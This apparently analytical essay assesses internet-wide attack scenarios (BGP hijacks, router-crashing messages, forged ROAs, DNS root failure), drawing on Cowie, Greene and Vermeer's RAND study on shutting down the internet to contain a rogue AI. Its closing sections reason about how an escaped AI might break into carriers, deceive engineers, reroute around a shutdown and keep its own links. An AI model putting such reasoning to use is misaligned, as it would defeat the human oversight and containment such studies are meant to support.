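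Cowie thought mass hijacking was implausible. To divert traffic, a false route has to be shorter or more specific than the genuine one. Many genuine routes were already as specific as other networks would accept, so the attacker could beat them only with a shorter path. Replacing each of the other routes would take more than one false route. To hide so many new routes, the attacker would need the help of a network that already announced tens of thousands. That network would also have to be close to the centre of the internet, because packets typically changed hands only three or four times and one extra step would make a false route unattractive. Cowie concluded that the attacker would almost certainly need one of the dozen or so largest carriers, most of which had safeguards against this.

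Even with such a carrier, the attack would work badly. Networks near the attacker might switch to the false route, but those near each victim would keep using the genuine one, so the victims would mainly lose contact with the attacker's part of the internet. Cowie compared this to local censorship. The diverted traffic would then flood the attacker's network and knock it offline.

Cable cuts worried him less, because providers respond to each one by laying new cables and buying alternative routes. In Renesys's experience, each cut did less harm than comparable earlier ones.

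Cowie took the idea of a BGP message that crashes routers more seriously, because this had already happened by accident three times in 2009 alone. For the attack to spread, some makers' routers would have to pass the message on while others crashed. He estimated that Cisco and Juniper made more than 60% of the internet's infrastructure routers, down from more than 90% in 2005, and nobody could update hundreds of thousands of machines quickly. He called this attack "just barely Plausible", though he doubted that anyone could aim it at a target smaller than the whole planet.

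### Which of his premises still hold

APNIC's *Weekly Routing Table Report* (2010) gives the number of routes in the week of Cowie's essay, and APNIC's *Routing Table Report* (2010) gives the number of networks two weeks later. The October 2026 figures come from the same series, as posted to RIPE's mailing list.

| Seen from APNIC's router in Japan | April–May 2010 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IPv4 routes | 319,297 | 1,083,516 |
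| ASes | 33,946 | 79,532 |
| ASes that carry routes for others | 4,480 | 11,176 |
| Average path length | 3.6 | 4.7 |

The growth of the routing table makes a mass hijack harder to hide. About 393,000 of today's routes are for blocks larger than a /24. Hijacking each with two more-specific routes would take about 786,000 routes, nearly two and a half times the whole table of 2010. Amazon, which originates more routes than any other network, originates only 18,036.

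Longer paths help the attacker a little, because a false path is more likely to be shorter than the genuine one. But the average path length apparently includes AS numbers that operators repeat on purpose, and it gives a branch office's route the same weight as Google's. Huston argues that large services increasingly deliver content over private networks that connect directly to users' access providers, so users depend less on public transit. The genuine path has probably become shorter since 2010 for the destinations whose loss most people would notice.

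Filtering has improved the most. Cowie wrote before networks could use RPKI to reject false origins. *Internet Kill Switches Demystified* (Rothenberger, Asoni and colleagues, 2017) cites a figure from the US standards agency NIST that only about 6% of IPv4 routes had a ROA in 2017. APNIC counted valid ROAs for 59% of routes in January 2026 and 55% in October, though the October figure may be too low, as explained earlier. On either count, if an attacker announced the whole table under one AS number, every network that rejects invalid routes would reject more than half of it. Forging the origins would get around part of this protection.

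However, this protection depends on a few validator programs. In *rpkiller* (2023), van Hove, van der Ham-de Vos and van Rijswijk-Deij found threats that together could have let an attacker disrupt all of these programs worldwide, and they warned the developers. Such an attack would restore some of the conditions of 2010.

Later events weakened other parts of Cowie's case. He bet that the 2010 leak would be China Telecom's last, but nine years later the company spread the Safe Host leak. The Softaculous hijacker reached most of the internet from a small hosting company, so a single false route doesn't have to start at a large carrier, though an attack on tens of thousands of destinations probably still does.

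Cowie was also too confident that networks near a victim would ignore the attack. They do when the false and genuine routes have the same prefix length, but they prefer a more-specific false route however close they are to the victim. Most addresses are in blocks larger than a /24, so they lack the protection he described unless filters or strict ROAs provide it.

Cowie's figures for router makers' market shares are a poor guide to the risk of a crashing message, because such a message does most harm where different makers' routers react to it differently, as in May 2025. A more varied market leaves fewer routers exposed to any one flaw, but it also makes it more likely that routers will react differently to the same message. The error handling in RFC 7606 has reduced the danger since 2010, while AI has made flaws easier to find. Cowie still seems right to rank this as the most plausible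 of his three attacks.

### When the attacker's own network floods

The flooding argument gives a strong reason to doubt that a state would attack from its own national carrier, because the attack would cut off the state's own banks and ministries. It also applies to thieves and spies, who need the diverted traffic to arrive.

This argument is much weaker against an attacker who only wants an outage, because packets dropped by a full link never reach their destination. Overloaded links made the Allegheny leak of June 2019 worse in the same way. An intruder using somebody else's network also might not care about flooding it.

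A flood can still limit such an attacker. Routers in a BGP session regularly send each other short messages to show that the session is working, and a router that stops receiving them closes it. If the flood crowds out these messages, the false routes disappear and the traffic returns to its normal path. Many operators give these messages priority, so the flood would not necessarily end the attack. An intruder who controls the router over the flooded link may also lose contact with it, and then cannot respond when engineers filter the routes.

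A short attack would avoid most of the flood. In a comment on Cowie's essay, Suresh Ramasubramanian suggested that an attacker could use a brief, apparently accidental leak as cover for hijacking a few chosen prefixes. Such a leak could hide a crime, but it would probably not cause large-scale disruption.

### Greene on the people who run the networks

In Senki's *Can Nation-State BGP Hijack Parts of the Internet?*, network security engineer Barry Greene accepts that a state could use hacked routers around the world to inject false routes and cause disruption. But he thinks the operators of other networks would find the disruption and end it.

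Network operators can use public routing data to watch a false route spread, and public "looking glass" servers to test paths from inside each other's networks. Many know one another from regular meetings and phone each other when something looks wrong.

Once network operators find the source, they can filter its routes or disconnect it, which Greene calls de-peering. Each large operator would do this to protect its own customers, without waiting for government permission. His example is McColo, an American hosting company that other networks cut off in 2008. He expects an intelligent state attacker to foresee the same response.

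Greene adds that networks do not follow national borders. When Egypt cut its internet connections where cables come ashore, satellite connections kept working. A government may therefore control less of the routing in its own territory than it thinks.

McColo is a weak precedent for a conflict with a state, because cutting off a hosting company harms far fewer bystanders than cutting off a national carrier. The Telegram hijack of 2026 was visible to everyone and still lasted at least 13 hours. Disconnection is also less useful in Greene's starting case, where hacked routers in many countries announce false routes, because operators would be dealing with many innocent networks rather than a single offender.

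The operators also need working communications. Rothenberger and colleagues warn that an attacker may have taken down the email and support forums engineers would need for repairs. Looking glass servers and public route collectors depend on the internet too. Greene's argument is therefore strongest for an attack that leaves most of the internet running. He considers apathy the biggest problem in routing security, which is consistent with the repeated cases of missing filters.

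### Vermeer's RAND paper

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assumes that an AI has escaped human control, is spreading around the world and threatens an imminent catastrophe. Vermeer told Vox (*How to kill a rogue AI*, 2026) that people proposed "wild options" for such an emergency without considering whether they would work or would cause as many problems as they solved.

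He examines three responses that the United States might carry out quickly and alone. One is to set off nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics. Another is to release specialised AI tools that compete with the rogue system or remove it. The third is to shut down the internet, which would make it harder for the AI to copy itself to new computers and coordinate the copies.

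His argument about BGP centres on the Tier 1 carriers, the networks that reach every destination through peering and buy no transit. He expects that nearly the whole internet would become unreachable if almost all of them withdrew their routes at once. But a government would have to control most of them simultaneously, and many are outside the United States. There is also no official list of them. Their different policies would make a coordinated withdrawal difficult, and monitoring systems would detect it and probably trigger automatic reversals or filtering.

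Vermeer also considers the worldwide domain name system (DNS). Twelve organisations run the root servers at the top of it, nine of them headquartered in the United States. If the root servers stopped, stored copies of their data would keep names working for a while, but he expects most lookups to fail after about a day. An AI could avoid the problem by using IP addresses directly.

He rules out physically disconnecting everything because there are more than 1,500 exchange points and some 600 active or planned submarine cables, as well as satellites and private links. He writes that measures against BGP and DNS "may represent feasible approaches" to a global shutdown, "at least temporarily". But he concludes that none of the technical options is likely to be reliable, and that governments should concentrate on planning ahead and preventing the emergency.

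### Weak points in the BGP analysis

Vermeer writes that about 200,000 ASes would have to withdraw their routes to make the entire internet unreachable. APNIC counted 77,588 ASes in the month he published. The total of allocated AS numbers is also well below 200,000. The registries had allocated 51,733 of the newer, longer numbers by October 2026, and the older format allows only about 64,500 public ones. The error has little effect on his argument, which depends on the largest carriers.

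A more important problem is that Vermeer at one point describes those carriers withdrawing the prefixes they control themselves, which would not be enough for a shutdown. In the example from earlier sections, the national carrier AS 64498 could do that and still pass the company's route to the university, which would notice little. The carrier would also have to stop carrying everyone else's routes, which would be a far larger intervention and draw objections from many more customers.

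Even then, some traffic would continue. Vermeer notes that large content companies have private links and even their own undersea cables, which he says complicate physical disconnection. They would also complicate a shutdown through the Tier 1 carriers, because traffic on a private link does not cross those carriers.

Vermeer probably overestimates how fast networks would reverse the change. One of his sources is Medina and Kesavan's analysis of the 2020 CenturyLink outage. Cloudflare moved its own traffic automatically during that outage, but NTT took three hours to route around CenturyLink. A government that controlled the carriers could also order their staff not to reverse the change.

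### The reliance on BGPsec

Vermeer suggests exploiting BGPsec, which uses signed paths, as an alternative to controlling the carriers. Whoever controlled the registries' keys could revoke the carriers' certificates, and other networks would then reject the carriers' announcements.

Vermeer acknowledges that few networks have adopted BGPsec and cites a 2022 survey of MANRS participants in which only 15% had reviewed or tested an early version. His source for the idea is Rothenberger and colleagues, who assumed, to save space, that every network used BGPsec and that none could fall back on ordinary BGP. Without that assumption, operators could turn BGPsec off. Rothenberger and colleagues answer that an attacker powerful enough to trigger the shutdown could then hijack prefixes in ordinary BGP. That may be true, but the attacker would again face the obstacles that Cowie described.

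Vermeer also mentions a root authority that certifies all the Tier 1 carriers. In practice, each of the five regional registries has its own root, so the attacker would have to control several organisations on different continents.

Revoking a certificate would do much less harm under origin validation, which many networks use, than under BGPsec, because the affected routes would only become "not found". False ROAs, like those used against Orange España, are more dangerous. An intruder who took over a registry's systems could, in principle, invalidate routes across much of a continent, and this seems a more realistic concern today than an attack on BGPsec. Operators could respond by ignoring the false records or switching off validation, which would restore the routes but remove the protection. Rothenberger and colleagues estimate that recovery from a stolen registry key would take less than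 48 hours, though their estimate is for BGPsec.

### A government shutting down the internet, and an AI doing it

Vermeer's finding does not apply directly to an AI attacker, because a government has powers that the attacker would lack. A government could give orders to carriers in its own country, negotiate with allied governments and keep engineers from undoing the change. An AI would have to break into the same carriers or deceive their staff, who would try to restore service as soon as they noticed.

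In Vermeer's scenario, the government has to stop a capable AI from communicating at all, which is much harder than disrupting human communications. He thinks such an AI might configure new routes through smaller networks. Some people could do the same, but more slowly, and ordinary users could not. A shutdown that failed to contain an AI might therefore still be a disaster for people.

RAND has also studied the opposite case, in which AI agents are the attackers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which Vermeer co-wrote, describes four exercises in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The attack was a premise of the exercises, so they are not evidence that AI agents could carry it out.

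An attacker may also be satisfied with much less than a global shutdown. Rothenberger and colleagues point out that Egypt, Libya, Syria and Iraq have all cut their own connections through state-run providers. These governments did not need to control the world's Tier 1 carriers to do this. An intruder who controlled a country's few international carriers could probably cause a similar outage, because neighbouring networks accept route withdrawals. Sustaining the outage would be much harder for the intruder, since the carriers' engineers would be working to end it. In a country with many independent carriers, the main obstacle would be getting access to enough of them.

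Vermeer's doubts about a total shutdown therefore say little about a regional outage lasting several hours.

### What an AI would lose

An AI that shut down the internet could also cut itself off. An agent that relies on a model in a distant data centre for every step would stop, even if the computer carrying out its commands still worked. Copies in several data centres might each keep running but could no longer divide work the way the Hugging Face agents did.

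Vermeer considers a shutdown because it would stop a rogue AI from spreading and coordinating. An AI that wanted to spread would therefore have a reason to keep the internet running. It might prefer to disrupt its opponents' communications and leave its own intact, but this would require much more control over the outcome. Rothenberger and colleagues define "precision" as the share of the damage that falls inside the intended target area. A message that crashes routers would have very low precision if Cowie is right that nobody could aim it. The attack Cowie found most plausible would therefore be among the least useful to an AI that depends on the internet.

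A model running on a computer inside the victim's network would not need an outside connection. It would have to be small enough for the hardware there, so it would probably be less capable than models in large data centres. If the network were cut off, the model could keep reacting to engineers' repairs for as long as it could reach the routers, but it could no longer see public route collectors or direct an attack elsewhere.

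An AI agent's dependence on the internet would also not deter a person who used the agent as a tool and was willing to lose it, or an agent that failed to foresee the consequences. For example, one agent planned a scan of DN42 that would probably have cut off the agent's own access to the network.
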